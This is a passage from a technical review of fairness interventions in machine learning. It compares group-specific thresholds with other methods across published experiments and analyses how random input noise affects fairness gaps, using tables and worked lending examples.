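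Post-processing ranked differently for yes-or-no decisions than for scores. For decisions about public health insurance, the violation of demographic parity was measured separately for sex, age and race, and the largest one counted. A network without any fairness method was 78.8% accurate. With the violation limited to 0.10, thresholds reached 77.5% accuracy and exponentiated gradient 49.6%, and none of the other eight methods met the limit. At 0.30, they reached 78.3% and 72.3%, and again no other method met the limit. At 0.50, most methods met it, with an accuracy of around 79%.

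To evaluate scores, Defrance and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The network without a fairness method did so 81.2% of the time, as did an in-processing method that adds a fairness penalty to the training objective, at every limit they tried. Thresholds reached only 68% to 70%. This is a poor result for a lender whose staff want to see a ranking, but it is weak evidence of how well thresholds work for making decisions, because turning scores into decisions necessarily discards most of the ranking.

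The low accuracy of exponentiated gradient is harder to explain, since it was among the best competing methods in Cruz and Hardt's experiment, which included the same insurance task. Their best results with it used gradient boosting, so the low accuracy may come from how Defrance and colleagues combined it with a neural network.

The school dataset has two labels for each of its 856 students. One is the actual outcome. The other is a guess at whether the student would succeed, made by people who saw some of the student's details. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses, which they assume are much more biased than the actual outcomes, and tested the models against both labels.

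When Defrance and colleagues tested models against the guesses, fairer models were less accurate, as in most studies, but when they tested against the actual outcomes, fairer models were more accurate. Methods with the better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the outcomes. They report this as a general pattern and do not discuss how thresholds performed, so it is not evidence against post-processing. With so few students, the ranking of individual methods would also be uncertain.

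The pattern still limits how far Cruz and Hardt's ranking applies to other datasets. They selected their model by its accuracy on the recorded labels. This criterion is reasonable for the census data, since Defrance and colleagues consider those labels free of label bias. On data like COMPAS, where the labels record arrests instead of offences, the most accurate model may be the one that most closely reproduces the bias in the labels.

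### Who gains and who loses

A gap can shrink because one group gets better decisions or because the other gets worse ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) separated these two causes in *Software Fairness Dilemma*. They applied eight methods to 44 tasks built from five datasets and four learning algorithms, and repeated each run 20 times. For the 32 tasks with a single protected attribute, they report average rates for the privileged group, which gets more favorable decisions to begin with, and for the unprivileged group. The table shows these rates for reweighing and for a post-processing method that equalizes odds. A positive decision is the favorable one.

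| | No method | Reweighing | Equalised odds post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive decisions, privileged | 0.489 | 0.446 | 0.465 |
| Positive decisions, unprivileged | 0.348 | 0.385 | 0.392 |
| True positive rate, privileged | 0.704 | 0.646 | 0.660 |
| True positive rate, unprivileged | 0.605 | 0.661 | 0.631 |
| False positive rate, privileged | 0.334 | 0.291 | 0.323 |
| False positive rate, unprivileged | 0.229 | 0.267 | 0.287 |

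Across all eight methods, the rate of positive decisions rose significantly for the unprivileged group in 64% of cases and fell significantly for the privileged group in 52%. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern and contrast it with earlier studies of image and text classifiers, where fairness methods worsened results for every group. The pattern is not exactly zero-sum, since post-processing lowered the privileged group's true positive rate by 4.3 points but raised the unprivileged group's by only 2.5. Many of the additional positive decisions in the unprivileged group went to people with a negative outcome, whose rate of positive decisions rose by 5.8 points.

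Chen and colleagues also applied one method, MirrorFair, to the unprivileged group alone. This avoided the losses for the privileged group and kept accuracy about the same. But the demographic parity gap was significantly larger than with the ordinary version in 16 of the 32 tasks and significantly smaller in only one.

### The 2026 comparison with language models

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight classical methods on Adult, COMPAS and the Taiwanese credit card data, and averaged the results over four learning algorithms. The gap in the table is the average of the true positive and false positive gaps. The last two columns describe whichever of the other seven classical methods had the smallest gap.

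| Task | Accuracy, base model | Gap, base model | Accuracy, equalised odds post-processing | Gap, equalised odds post-processing | Accuracy, best other method | Gap, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.849 | 0.086 | 0.826 | 0.026 | 0.845 | 0.037 |
| Adult, race | 0.849 | 0.057 | 0.841 | 0.027 | 0.847 | 0.017 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.646 | 0.259 | 0.609 | 0.028 | 0.647 | 0.046 |
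| COMPAS, race | 0.646 | 0.257 | 0.605 | 0.030 | 0.638 | 0.048 |
| Credit, sex | 0.813 | 0.018 | 0.809 | 0.014 | 0.813 | 0.011 |
| Credit, age | 0.813 | 0.047 | 0.804 | 0.027 | 0.818 | 0.029 |

Post-processing had the smallest gap on four of the six tasks, but it lost up to four points of accuracy, and other methods came close while losing less. Islam and colleagues likewise found that post-processing reduced accuracy by 2 to 5%. This seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt.

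Much of the contradiction probably comes from differences in the version of post-processing used. Li and colleagues describe their version as changing output labels. Hardt and colleagues include a version that starts from yes-or-no decisions and reverses some of them at random, but they expect scores to give better results because they carry more information. In the lender's example, the decision-only version would refuse a random 22% of the men the base model approves and approve a random 6% of the women it refuses. Both groups would have a true positive rate of 0.625 and a false positive rate of 0.156, with an accuracy of 0.71. Thresholds on the scores achieved the same fairness with an accuracy of 0.74. The decision-only version also aims for exact equality, so Cruz and Hardt's objection about unequal levels of fairness applies too.

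Li and colleagues tested another post-processing method, reject-option classification, which changes decisions about people close to the cut-off. On Adult with sex as the protected attribute, it reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.181 to 0.036, but the averaged equalised odds gap rose from 0.086 to 0.118 and accuracy fell to 0.776. Results for one post-processing method therefore do not apply to all of them.

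They mainly compared the classical methods with large language models. They turned each person's record into text, added 16 labeled examples, and asked GPT-4o-mini for a prediction, trying eight ways of choosing the examples to make the predictions fairer. On average, the classical methods' fairness gaps were 48% to 60% smaller and their accuracy was 11% higher. The ranking on Adult stayed the same with four stronger models, including GPT-5. Two small models fine-tuned on all the training data performed roughly as well as the classical methods, with no significant advantage in fairness.

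Earlier studies reported better fairness for language models. Li and colleagues trace this to the studies' test sets, which had equal numbers from each combination of group and label. When Li and colleagues replaced such a set with a random sample from Adult, the language models' average demographic parity gap more than doubled.

In the lender's table, the base model's demographic parity gap is 0.25, partly because two thirds of the men repaid and only half of the women did. In a test set where half of each sex repaid, the same model would have the same true and false positive rates, but it would approve 35% of women and 50% of men, so the gap would be 0.15.

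### Training and test data from the same source

Apart from the school outcomes and the rebalanced samples, nearly all of these experiments split one dataset at random, so the training and test data share the same defects. If a survey understates women's incomes, both parts will understate them, and thresholds fitted to those figures will look fair in the test. The medical survey in Cruz and Hardt's experiment is a partial exception, because they trained on panels from 2015 and early 2016 and tested on a later 2016 panel.

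Random splits also particularly suit threshold optimisation, because with hundreds of thousands of validation records from the same survey and year, Cruz and Hardt could estimate each group's score distributions almost exactly. If a lender's new applications contained more errors than its old records, its cut-offs would be based on outdated distributions, and neither the 11,000 models nor the near-optimality theorem shows how large the gap would then become.

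## Experiments that add random noise to the inputs

Small and colleagues added random noise to five benchmark datasets to test how robust fairness methods are to errors in their inputs. They compared a base model with the correlation remover, exponentiated gradient and threshold optimisation. On clean data, threshold optimisation usually had the smallest fairness gaps. As the noise increased, its gaps usually grew, while those of the base model and the other two methods usually shrank.

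Small and colleagues first posted the study in July 2022, and it appeared in the journal *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* in 2025.

### How the noise works

The strength of the noise is a number k, which runs from 0 to 10. To each value in a continuous column, such as age, Small and colleagues add a random error ε from a Laplace distribution with scale k. Its density is

f(ε) = (1 / 2k) · e^(−|ε| / k)

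The distribution is symmetric around 0, so the column's average stays about the same, and it has a sharp peak there, so small errors are the most common. The average size of an error is k, and about 37% of errors are larger than k. The noise adds 2k² to the column's variance.

In a discrete column, such as occupation, the experiments redraw each entry with probability k/100. The new entry comes at random from the whole column, so each category keeps roughly the same share. If a lender's records list 60% of borrowers as employees, 30% as self-employed and 10% as retired, noise at k = 10 redraws 10% of the entries but changes only 5.4% of them, because some redrawn entries come out the same as before.

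The same k can therefore do very different amounts of damage. At k = 10, at least 90% of the entries in every discrete column are intact, while the damage to a continuous column depends on its units. An average error of 10 would be trivial for an income in dollars, but it would make the number of years in the current job almost useless.

Small and colleagues do not mention rescaling the columns before adding noise, although researchers often do this for algorithms such as support vector machines. If they had rescaled every continuous column to a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the noise would have been twice that of the column at k = 1 and 200 times at k = 10. But they call k = 1 an unusually small amount of noise for ACS Income, which suggests that they kept the original units. The continuous columns in that dataset are age and weekly working hours, so k = 1 would mean an average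 error of one year in age and one hour in working hours.

### The robustness ratio

Let M(f, X) be the fairness gap of a model f on the clean data X. To measure the effect of noise at level k, Small and colleagues make K noisy copies of the data, X̃₁ to X̃_K, and average the relative gaps:

Rₖ = (1/K) Σⱼ M(f, X̃ⱼ) / M(f, X)

The original formula also sums over individual records, but a single record has no gap between groups, so the version here uses the gap for the whole dataset.

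Suppose the lender's base model has a demographic parity gap of 0.25 on clean data and gaps of 0.21, 0.19 and 0.20 on three noisy copies. The relative gaps are 0.84, 0.76 and 0.80, so the robustness ratio, which is their average, is 0.80. Suppose group-specific thresholds have a gap of 0.02 on clean data and gaps of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.06 on the same noisy copies. Their robustness ratio is 3, even though their average gap under noise is less than a third of the base model's.

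A model counts as robust in this study if noise does not make it less fair, which means a ratio of at most 1. Small and colleagues expect the ratio to fall below 1 under strong noise because noise makes the groups' data more alike, which they have proved for normally distributed features. This argument assumes that every group's data receive the same noise. Errors that mainly affected women's incomes, for example, could make the groups' data less alike.

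### Results on the five datasets

Small and colleagues used a different training algorithm for each dataset.

| Dataset | Training algorithm | Protected attribute | Continuous columns | Discrete columns | Noisy copies (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income (California) | stochastic gradient descent | sex | 2 | 8 | 100 |
| COMPAS | decision tree | race | 1 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Bank Marketing | naive Bayes | marital status | 10 | 7 | 100 |
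| German Credit | support vector machine | sex | 7 | 13 | 100 |
| Law School | logistic regression | race | 3 | 9 | 100 |

The experiments measured four gaps on each dataset: demographic parity, equalised odds, equal opportunity, and the difference in false positive rates alone. Across all datasets, the four strategies, including the base model, give 80 curves of the gap against the noise level.

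On ACS Income, thresholds did well on all four measures without noise but were the only method that became consistently less fair as noise increased. The largest change was in demographic parity, where Small and colleagues report a ratio of about 100 at k = 1 and about 27 as k approaches 10. At k = 10, the ratio for the base model and the other two methods was below 1 on every measure. However, with very weak noise (k between 0 and 1), all methods had larger false positive gaps than on clean data.

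The figure of 100 is doubtful because the highest mark on the demographic parity ratio plot is 10, which leaves room for a ratio of 27 but not 100. The plot for false positive rates has a mark at 100, so the number may belong there. If 100 is correct for demographic parity, the gap shrank by almost three quarters between k = 1 and k = 10, which does not fit the description of a method that gets steadily worse.

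On COMPAS, thresholds had the smallest demographic parity gap on clean data, but the gap grew about twentyfold and was the largest at k = 10. The correlation remover and exponentiated gradient began with nearly the same gap as the base model, perhaps partly because of the decision tree. A tree can exploit differences between groups that remain after the correlation remover has equalised the averages. A deep tree can also fit its training data so closely that the changing weights in exponentiated gradient have little effect.

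Thresholds do not stand out in the same way on the other three measures for COMPAS. Under strong noise, all methods ended with similar gaps. The ratio for equalised odds grew most for thresholds, but the curves for all methods had similar shapes. The equal opportunity gap grew for every method, including the base model, so noise does not always make an untreated model fairer.

On Bank Marketing, thresholds became less fair on demographic parity, equalised odds and false positive rates, while the other methods became fairer. On equal opportunity, the methods were almost indistinguishable. Weak noise caused nearly all of the thresholds' loss of fairness. Between k = 2 and k = 10, their ratio changed by an average of between −0.006 and 0.001 per unit of k on every measure except equal opportunity, or by less than 0.05 over the whole interval.

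Results were least consistent on German Credit. Thresholds again moved away from their initial fairness. On equal opportunity, the ratio was also above 1 for the base model and exponentiated gradient at every noise level, and for the correlation remover under weak noise. Under weak noise, exponentiated gradient was also unstable on equalised odds and false positive rates.

Even without noise, the correlation remover had a larger equal opportunity gap on German Credit than the base model. Small and colleagues suggest that, because one group is much smaller, the method removed the data's dependence on one group but not on the other. This is unconvincing, because with two groups the method removes the difference between their averages, so it cannot remove the dependence on only one of them. A simpler explanation is that the correlation remover ignores the labels, so it may increase a gap that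 depends on them.

The German Credit results deserve little weight. The dataset's coding makes it impossible to recover the applicants' sex, which was the protected attribute. Small and colleagues also describe bad credit ratings as almost three times as common as good ones, when 70% of the applicants are good risks, so it is unclear which outcome they counted as positive. By their count, only 109 people (10.9% of the records) belong to the smaller group and have a positive label, so the true positive rate for this group would have a standard error of up to 0.05 even if all of them were in the test data.

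On Law School, the base model had particularly large gaps in equalised odds and false positive rates, but noise did not widen them. The correlation remover was also robust. Thresholds had ratios above 1 on all four measures. Exponentiated gradient also did poorly on demographic parity and equal opportunity, and on some measures its ratio exceeded 1 even under weak noise. Small and colleagues find instability under weak noise more surprising than instability under strong noise, because small changes in the data should not cause large relative changes in fairness.

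Thresholds therefore lost fairness on all five datasets, with five different training algorithms, so a single dataset or algorithm is unlikely to be the cause. There is less evidence that they become the least fair method under strong noise. The clearest case is demographic parity on COMPAS, but on the other measures for that dataset they ended up no worse than the competing methods. According to the abstract, the correlation remover and exponentiated gradient become fairer as noise increases, but this does not hold for equal opportunity on COMPAS or for exponentiated gradient on Law School.

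### How large the gaps became

A ratio of 20 or 27 is less alarming than it sounds, given the scales of the plots. The table gives the highest mark on the scale for each gap. Every curve fits on its plot, so no method had a gap much above that mark at any noise level.

| Dataset | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | False positive rates | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.03 | 0.035 |
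| COMPAS | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| German Credit | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Law School | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

On ACS Income, even the least fair method had an equalised odds gap below 0.04 at every noise level. Differences this small would hardly affect a lender's choice of method. On Law School, gaps could reach about 0.40, so the choice could matter a great deal.

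The scales also imply that the clean gaps for thresholds were small. On COMPAS, the demographic parity gap stayed below 0.18, which would have been the next mark on the scale. Because the gap for thresholds grew twentyfold, the clean gap must have been below 0.01. On ACS Income, the gap grew 27-fold and stayed below 0.12, so the clean gap must have been below 0.005.

Gaps this small are hard to measure. COMPAS has 7,214 records, and about a third of the defendants are white. Even if the test data included every record, the demographic parity gap would have a standard error of about 0.012, which is larger than the clean gap. For ACS Income, a test set of 40,000 people with equal numbers of men and women would give a standard error of about 0.005.

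Small and colleagues do not describe how they split the data into training and test records, and the split affects what the ratio means. If they measured the clean gap on the same records they used to choose the thresholds, it would be close to 0 by construction and would have grown on any new sample, even one without noise. If they measured it on new records, a clean gap smaller than its standard error was partly luck. Averaging over 1,000 noisy copies does not solve this problem, because every copy's gap is divided by the same clean gap.

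The gap on COMPAS still grew, since thresholds had the smallest demographic parity gap without noise and the largest with it. But the factor of 20 is unreliable because the clean gap was only 0.008. If the clean gap had been 0.02, the same gap under noise would have been only 8 times as large.

### Did the training data contain noise?

Small and colleagues never state outright whether they added noise only to new cases or also to the training data.

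Their robustness ratio uses the same model f in the numerator and the denominator, which suggests that they trained each model once, on clean data. Their mathematical analysis also keeps the thresholds fixed as noise increases, and they present the study as a way to help predict when a model may become unfair after deployment.

Their remarks about computing time suggest instead that they retrained the models for each noisy copy. They say they could test 1,000 noisy copies of COMPAS because the dataset is fairly small and decision trees are fast to optimize. They used the support vector machine on German Credit because it is the slowest algorithm and that dataset is the smallest. If they had trained each model only once, training time would have barely limited the number of noisy copies they could test.

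The results are easier to explain if the models and thresholds came from clean data. If the lender chose new thresholds on noisy records, those thresholds would equalise approval rates on those records and nearly equalise them on other records with the same noise. The demographic parity gap should then stay small, whatever happens to accuracy. The gap can grow much more easily if the thresholds stay the same while the noise changes the scores. The experiments therefore probably test the effect of errors in new cases, and a lender can learn little from them about errors in its training data.

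It is also unclear whether the noise affected the protected attribute. Small and colleagues include the protected attribute among the input columns in their notation, and their diagram of the procedure marks protected features in bold. In the mathematical analysis, they write that they "add noise to the protected class". But the noise level in that analysis runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, so the remark may apply only to the analysis.

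If the researchers did apply the rule for discrete columns to sex, then at k = 10 about 5% of people in a dataset with equal numbers of men and women would be recorded as the wrong sex. Threshold optimisation and the correlation remover would treat these people as members of the wrong group. The errors would also affect the measured gap, unless the researchers used the true groups to measure it. They do not say which groups they used.

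### Fairer or merely useless?

Small and colleagues deliberately measure fairness but not predictive performance. They note that strong noise makes predictions less accurate but do not report by how much for each method, so a shrinking gap is hard to interpret.

If noise destroyed all the information in the lender's features and the lender approved everyone, every gap would be 0 and the robustness ratio would be 0, its best possible value. On Bank Marketing, a model that predicted that no client would take out a deposit would also have gaps of 0 and would be right about 88% of the time. The correlation remover's shrinking gaps could mean that its predictions remain useful and fair despite the noise, or that they have become nearly the same for everyone. Accuracy alone might not distinguish these cases on Bank Marketing, so balanced accuracy would be a better check.

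The comparison with thresholds has the same weakness. At k = 10, thresholds might have a larger gap than the base model but better predictions for both groups, or they might have a larger gap and worse predictions. A lender would choose differently in these two cases, but the published gaps are not enough to tell them apart.

### What the design leaves open

The exceptions are difficult to explain because each dataset has its own training algorithm. On COMPAS, for example, noise increased the equal opportunity gap for every method, but on ACS Income the gap at k = 10 was smaller than on clean data for every method except thresholds. The COMPAS result could be due to the data or to the decision tree trained on it. Testing this would require training a decision tree on the other datasets and other algorithms on COMPAS.

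Small and colleagues show 80 of the 400 curves that five datasets, five algorithms, four strategies and four measures would give. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that they had used ten datasets and were showing only some of the results for brevity, but the later version gives the number as five. They released further results online. For such problems, Simson proposes multiverse analysis in a thesis on machine learning practice. Researchers run many combinations of reasonable choices and report how the conclusion varies. This also makes it harder to select, deliberately or not, the combinations in which a method looks fair.

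Small and colleagues test only one method from each family. They list as open questions whether other methods would behave similarly, and whether robustness depends more on the training algorithm or on the point at which a fairness method acts. Reweighing, for example, is a pre-processing method like the correlation remover, but it does not adjust new cases, so it might react differently to errors in them. Among post-processing methods, thresholds that permit a small gap can use less randomization than thresholds that aim for exact equality, and noise could affect them differently.

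The experiments also add noise to discrete and continuous columns together, though a lender might want to distinguish their effects. On COMPAS, eight of the nine columns are discrete and keep at least 90% of their entries at k = 10. The single continuous column may therefore have caused much of the damage, particularly if its values are small. Adding noise to one type of column at a time would have shown whether it did. It would also have clarified what "strong noise" means. Small and colleagues describe it as noise that dominates the original data, but at k = 10 this can be true only of the continuous columns.

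Real errors are also seldom as regular as this noise. The experiments use the same error distribution for everyone and add noise to each column separately. If a bank branch entered incomes in the wrong currency, many customers' records would be wrong in the same way, and if most of those customers belonged to one group, that group's average income would shift. Laplace noise leaves averages nearly unchanged, so it does not test this case.

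### Errors that affect individuals near a cut-off

Noise can change the treatment of individuals even if it leaves the gap between groups unchanged. In *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023), Small, Sokol and colleagues object to the fixed probabilities that threshold optimisation uses between two cut-offs, because a person's chance of a positive prediction jumps at each cut-off. In the hospital example from Fairlearn's guide, an error that moves a woman's score from 0.095 to 0.097 can raise her chance of a positive prediction from 0 to 37.1%.

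They argue that a slight change in the data, such as an imprecise measurement or a human mistake, should never dramatically affect someone's chances. They replace the fixed probability with a curve ζₐ(r), where the probability for a person in group a changes gradually with their score r. A small error in the score then changes that person's chances only slightly. The groups' overall rates can still diverge under stronger noise, because they depend on how each group's scores are distributed along the curve.

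## Why group-specific thresholds do well under small noise and badly under large noise

Group-specific thresholds treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. On clean data this offsets a difference between the groups' scores. Small and colleagues argue that noise makes the groups more alike while the thresholds stay the same, so the old correction becomes a bias in the opposite direction. This argument explains some of their results, but how well it holds depends heavily on the kind of noise.

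### Noise makes the groups' data alike

Small and colleagues measure how similar two groups are with the Bhattacharyya distance. If a feature has density p(x) among women and q(x) among men, then

BC = ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx and D = −ln BC

The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions (BC = 1) to infinity for distributions that don't overlap (BC = 0).

Their Theorem 1 concerns a feature that is normally distributed in both groups, with averages μ₀ and μ₁ and variances σ₀² and σ₁². Adding normal noise with variance k² to everyone's value gives

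D = (μ₀ − μ₁)² / (4(σ₀² + σ₁² + 2k²)) + ½ ln[ (σ₀² + σ₁² + 2k²) / (2√((σ₀² + k²)(σ₁² + k²))) ]

The first term comes from the difference in averages and the second from the difference in spread. As k grows, both terms go to 0, the first because its denominator grows and the second because the fraction inside the logarithm approaches 1. If the averages are 0 and 1 and both variances are 1, the distance falls from 0.125 without noise to 0.025 at k = 2 and 0.001 at k = 10.

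The experiments used Laplace noise for continuous columns, and it has the same effect because its variance also grows without bound. Redrawing every entry in a discrete column would also make the groups' data identical, but the experiments redrew at most about 10%, so these columns stayed far from the theorem's limit.

### From similar data to similar decisions

The next step uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes:

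TV = max over S of |P(X ∈ S | A = 0) − P(X ∈ S | A = 1)|

A rule that ignores group membership approves the same set S of feature combinations for women and men. Its demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of falling in S, so the gap cannot exceed TV. TV is at most √(1 − BC²), so it goes to 0 whenever the Bhattacharyya distance does. In the example with averages 0 and 1, TV falls from 0.383 without noise to 0.177 at k = 2 and 0.040 at k = 10.

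This only shows that the maximum possible gap shrinks. The actual gap may start well below the maximum and grow for a while. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) showed that adding the same amount of noise to everyone's features can create a difference between groups in average prediction error, even with unlimited data. On three real datasets, noise increased this difference when the groups had different distributions and did not affect it when their distributions were similar.

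A similar thing can happen with equal opportunity. Suppose women's scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 and men's with an average of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that exactly the people with scores above 0.5 repay, and that the lender approves exactly those people. Both true positive rates are then 1. If new records contain normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the true positive rate falls to 0.71 for women and 0.79 for men. It falls further for women because the women who repay tend to be closer to the cut-off than the men who do. The equal opportunity gap grows from 0 to 0.08, while the demographic parity gap shrinks from 0.38 to 0.28. This may partly explain why noise increased the equal opportunity gap of every method on COMPAS, including the base model's.

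### What remains when the groups are alike

A rule that takes group membership into account can have a gap even if the groups' data are identical. Let f(x, a) be the probability that a person with features x in group a gets a positive decision. *FairSHAP* (2025), which proposes a pre-processing method, proves that if both groups have the same distribution of features, the demographic parity gap is at most the average of

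|f(x, 0) − f(x, 1)|

The first part of the bound is the average effect of changing only a person's recorded group. If the distributions differ, the total variation distance between them must be added. For a rule that ignores the group, the first part is 0, so only the distance remains. Noise can remove the distance but not the first part when the thresholds are group-specific.

With one fixed cut-off per group, the bound for identical distributions is also the exact gap. If the lender approves women with scores above 0.40 and men with scores above 0.60, group affects the decision only for people with scores between 0.40 and 0.60, so the gap is the share of people in that range.

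Theorem 3 in Small and colleagues' paper extends this to thresholds with randomization. Suppose people in group a with a score R above an upper cut-off Uₐ always get a positive decision, and those between a lower cut-off Lₐ and Uₐ get one with probability pₐ. When noise has made the groups' scores identical, the rate of positive decisions in group a is

pₐ P(R > Lₐ) + (1 − pₐ) P(R > Uₐ)

and the gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates. The remaining unfairness therefore depends on how different the cut-offs and probabilities are, and on how many people have scores in the affected range.

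Small and colleagues call this quantity the maximum gap due to noise, but it is only the limit that the gap approaches, and the gap can be larger at intermediate noise levels.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a lender has equal numbers of women and men. Women's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and men's with a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1.

With a common cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves 30.9% of women and 69.1% of men, a gap of 0.383. With a cut-off of 0 for women and 1 for men, it approves half of each group and the gap is 0.

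Suppose an error replaces a share q of the scores with random draws from the pooled scores of women and men. Under the common cut-off, people with replaced scores have the same chance of approval whatever their group, so the gap shrinks to 0.383(1 − q). Under the two cut-offs, the gap among people with correct scores is still 0. But a woman with a replaced score has a 67.1% chance of exceeding the women's cut-off of 0, while a man with a replaced score has a 32.9% chance of exceeding the men's cut-off of 1, so the overall gap is 0.341q in favor of women.

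The table also includes a half-strength correction, with cut-offs of 0.25 for women and 0.75 for men. Positive numbers mean an advantage for men, and negative numbers mean an advantage for women.

| Share of scores replaced (q) | Common cut-off of 0.5 | Cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75 | Cut-offs of 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.197 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.345 | 0.160 | −0.034 |
| 0.25 | 0.287 | 0.104 | −0.085 |
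| 0.50 | 0.191 | 0.011 | −0.171 |
| 0.75 | 0.096 | −0.082 | −0.256 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.175 | −0.341 |

The full correction is much fairer than the common cut-off under small noise but less fair once q exceeds about 0.53. Small and colleagues describe the same pattern in the summary of their experiments, with thresholds often the best method for small noise and the worst for large noise. Their results would not show the switch from favoring men to favoring women, because their fairness gaps are absolute values.

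If the groups differ only by a modest shift in their average scores, group-specific cut-offs give a smaller gap than a common cut-off until noise has closed about half the distance between those averages, whatever the size of the shift. The discrete noise in the experiments was much weaker than that. If a score is a sum of many discrete columns, replacing 10% of the entries moves the groups' averages about 10% closer together. In the illustration, the gap would then be about 0.04 with the two group-specific cut-offs and 0.35 with the common one.

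Small and colleagues used decision trees for COMPAS. These can be more sensitive to noise, because a single wrong entry can send a person down a different branch. COMPAS has eight discrete columns, so at the highest noise level 57% of people have at least one redrawn entry. If each of them got a completely new score, the noise would be just past the crossing point. But many redrawn entries keep their original value, and others don't affect the prediction, so discrete noise alone probably doesn't explain why thresholds had the largest demographic parity gap on this dataset.

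### Additive noise can leave the thresholds fair

For continuous columns, the experiments added errors to the existing values instead of replacing them, which makes a large difference in the illustration. Suppose everyone's score gets a random error from the same distribution. A woman is approved if her original score plus the error exceeds 0, and a man if his original score plus the error exceeds 1. Men's original scores have the same distribution as women's, shifted up by 1, so men and women are equally likely to be approved. The cut-offs of 0 and 1 therefore give a gap of exactly 0 however strong the noise is, and the common cut-off never becomes fairer.

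Theorem 1 still applies, because the noisy distributions overlap more and more. But they overlap because the scores are more spread out, while men's average is still 1 point higher than women's. The thresholds still correct for exactly this difference. So noise that replaces scores removes the difference the thresholds were meant to correct, but this kind of additive noise does not.

Additive noise can make thresholds unfair if the groups differ in spread as well as in average. Suppose men's scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the lender wants to approve 10% of each group. It needs cut-offs of 1.28 for women and 3.56 for men. A common cut-off of 2.71 would also approve 10% of all applicants, but the two groups' approval rates would differ widely.

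| Standard deviation of the noise | Gap, common cut-off | Gap, group-specific cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| 6 | 0.065 | 0.074 |

The two gaps cross here too, but only when the noise is several times larger than the original variation in women's scores, and they differ little afterwards. The gap for group-specific cut-offs also shrinks again as the noise gets stronger. With extreme noise, about half of each group exceeds any fixed cut-off, and both gaps approach 0.

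### Scores that saturate

To prove Theorem 3, Small and colleagues assume that very noisy inputs make the scores uniform, meaning that every value between the lowest and highest possible score is equally likely. With cut-offs of 0.40 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap would then approach 0.20.

Scores from logistic regression don't necessarily behave this way. Logistic regression uses an S-shaped curve to convert a weighted sum of the features into a probability, so large positive sums give scores close to 1 and large negative sums give scores close to 0. Strong additive noise makes most sums large, whether positive or negative, so few people get scores near the middle.

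A score of 0.40 corresponds to a sum of −0.41, and a score of 0.60 to a sum of 0.41. If noise leaves both groups' sums with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, only about 3% of people fall between the cut-offs, so the gap is 0.03 instead of 0.20. It shrinks further as the noise increases.

However, the result changes if the thresholds use the base model's yes-or-no predictions instead of its scores. Fairlearn, the software that Small and colleagues used, allows both. Before version 0.7, its threshold optimiser always used the model's standard prediction function, which returns a yes or no for most classifiers.

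Suppose the lender's base model approves 35% of women and 60% of men, and the lender wants to approve half of each group without using the scores. It can approve a random 23% of the women the model refuses and refuse a random sixth of the men the model approves. If noise then makes the model approve a random half of everybody, the final approval rates are 62% for women and 42% for men. The gap is 0.20, while the base model's gap under the same noise is 0. More noise does not reduce the 0.20 gap, because the random corrections depend only on the applicant's group and the model's yes or no.

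This could explain the results on Bank Marketing, where the thresholds lost most of their fairness under weak noise and then changed little. Small and colleagues do not say which version or setting of the software they used. But in their mathematical analysis of equalised odds, each probability depends on the base model's yes-or-no output, which suggests they may have used predictions rather than scores. A deep decision tree would behave similarly even with scores, because it gives many people a score of exactly 0 or 1.

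### Why the correlation remover behaves differently

In most of Small and colleagues' experiments, the correlation remover became fairer as the noise increased, even though the argument against thresholds should also apply to it, because its correction depends on the group too. In the worked example, it would calculate the difference between the groups' averages, add 0.5 to every woman's score and subtract 0.5 from every man's. A common cut-off of 0.5 on the adjusted scores is the same as cut-offs of 0 for women and 1 for men on the original scores. If the adjustment stays fixed while random draws replace some of the scores, it has the same gap as thresholds, 0.341q.

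One likely reason is that the correlation remover corrected less to begin with. On ACS Income, it improved on the base model's clean gap only for demographic parity, and on COMPAS its clean demographic parity gap was nearly the same as the base model's. With the half-strength correction in the table, the gap falls from 0.197 to 0.011 as the share of replaced scores rises from 0 to 0.5, because the noise removes the remaining advantage for men before the correction becomes too large. A method that eliminates the clean gap leaves no advantage for the noise to remove, so any noise of this kind moves the gap away from 0.

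The half-strength correction would therefore count as robust under moderate noise, while the full correction would not. But with 10% of the scores replaced, the full correction still has the smaller gap (0.034 against 0.160), so a lender that expects only occasional errors should prefer it despite its worse robustness ratio.

Another possible reason is that the correlation remover adapted to the noise. If Small and colleagues recalculated its adjustment on each noisy copy of the data, the adjustment would have shrunk along with the difference between the groups. They define the method as a transformation of a given dataset, which doesn't specify whether they did this.

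If the features don't include the recorded group, exponentiated gradient's final classifier ignores the group, so the total variation bound applies to it. The bound doesn't rule out larger gaps at intermediate noise levels, so the method's poor results on Law School don't contradict it. The bound applies to the base model under the same condition. If sex is one of its inputs, the model can still treat women and men differently after all the other features have become useless.

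### Fair only because the predictions are useless

A model that has lost all its information is only as fair as a coin toss or a constant prediction. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a constant prediction satisfies demographic parity by definition.

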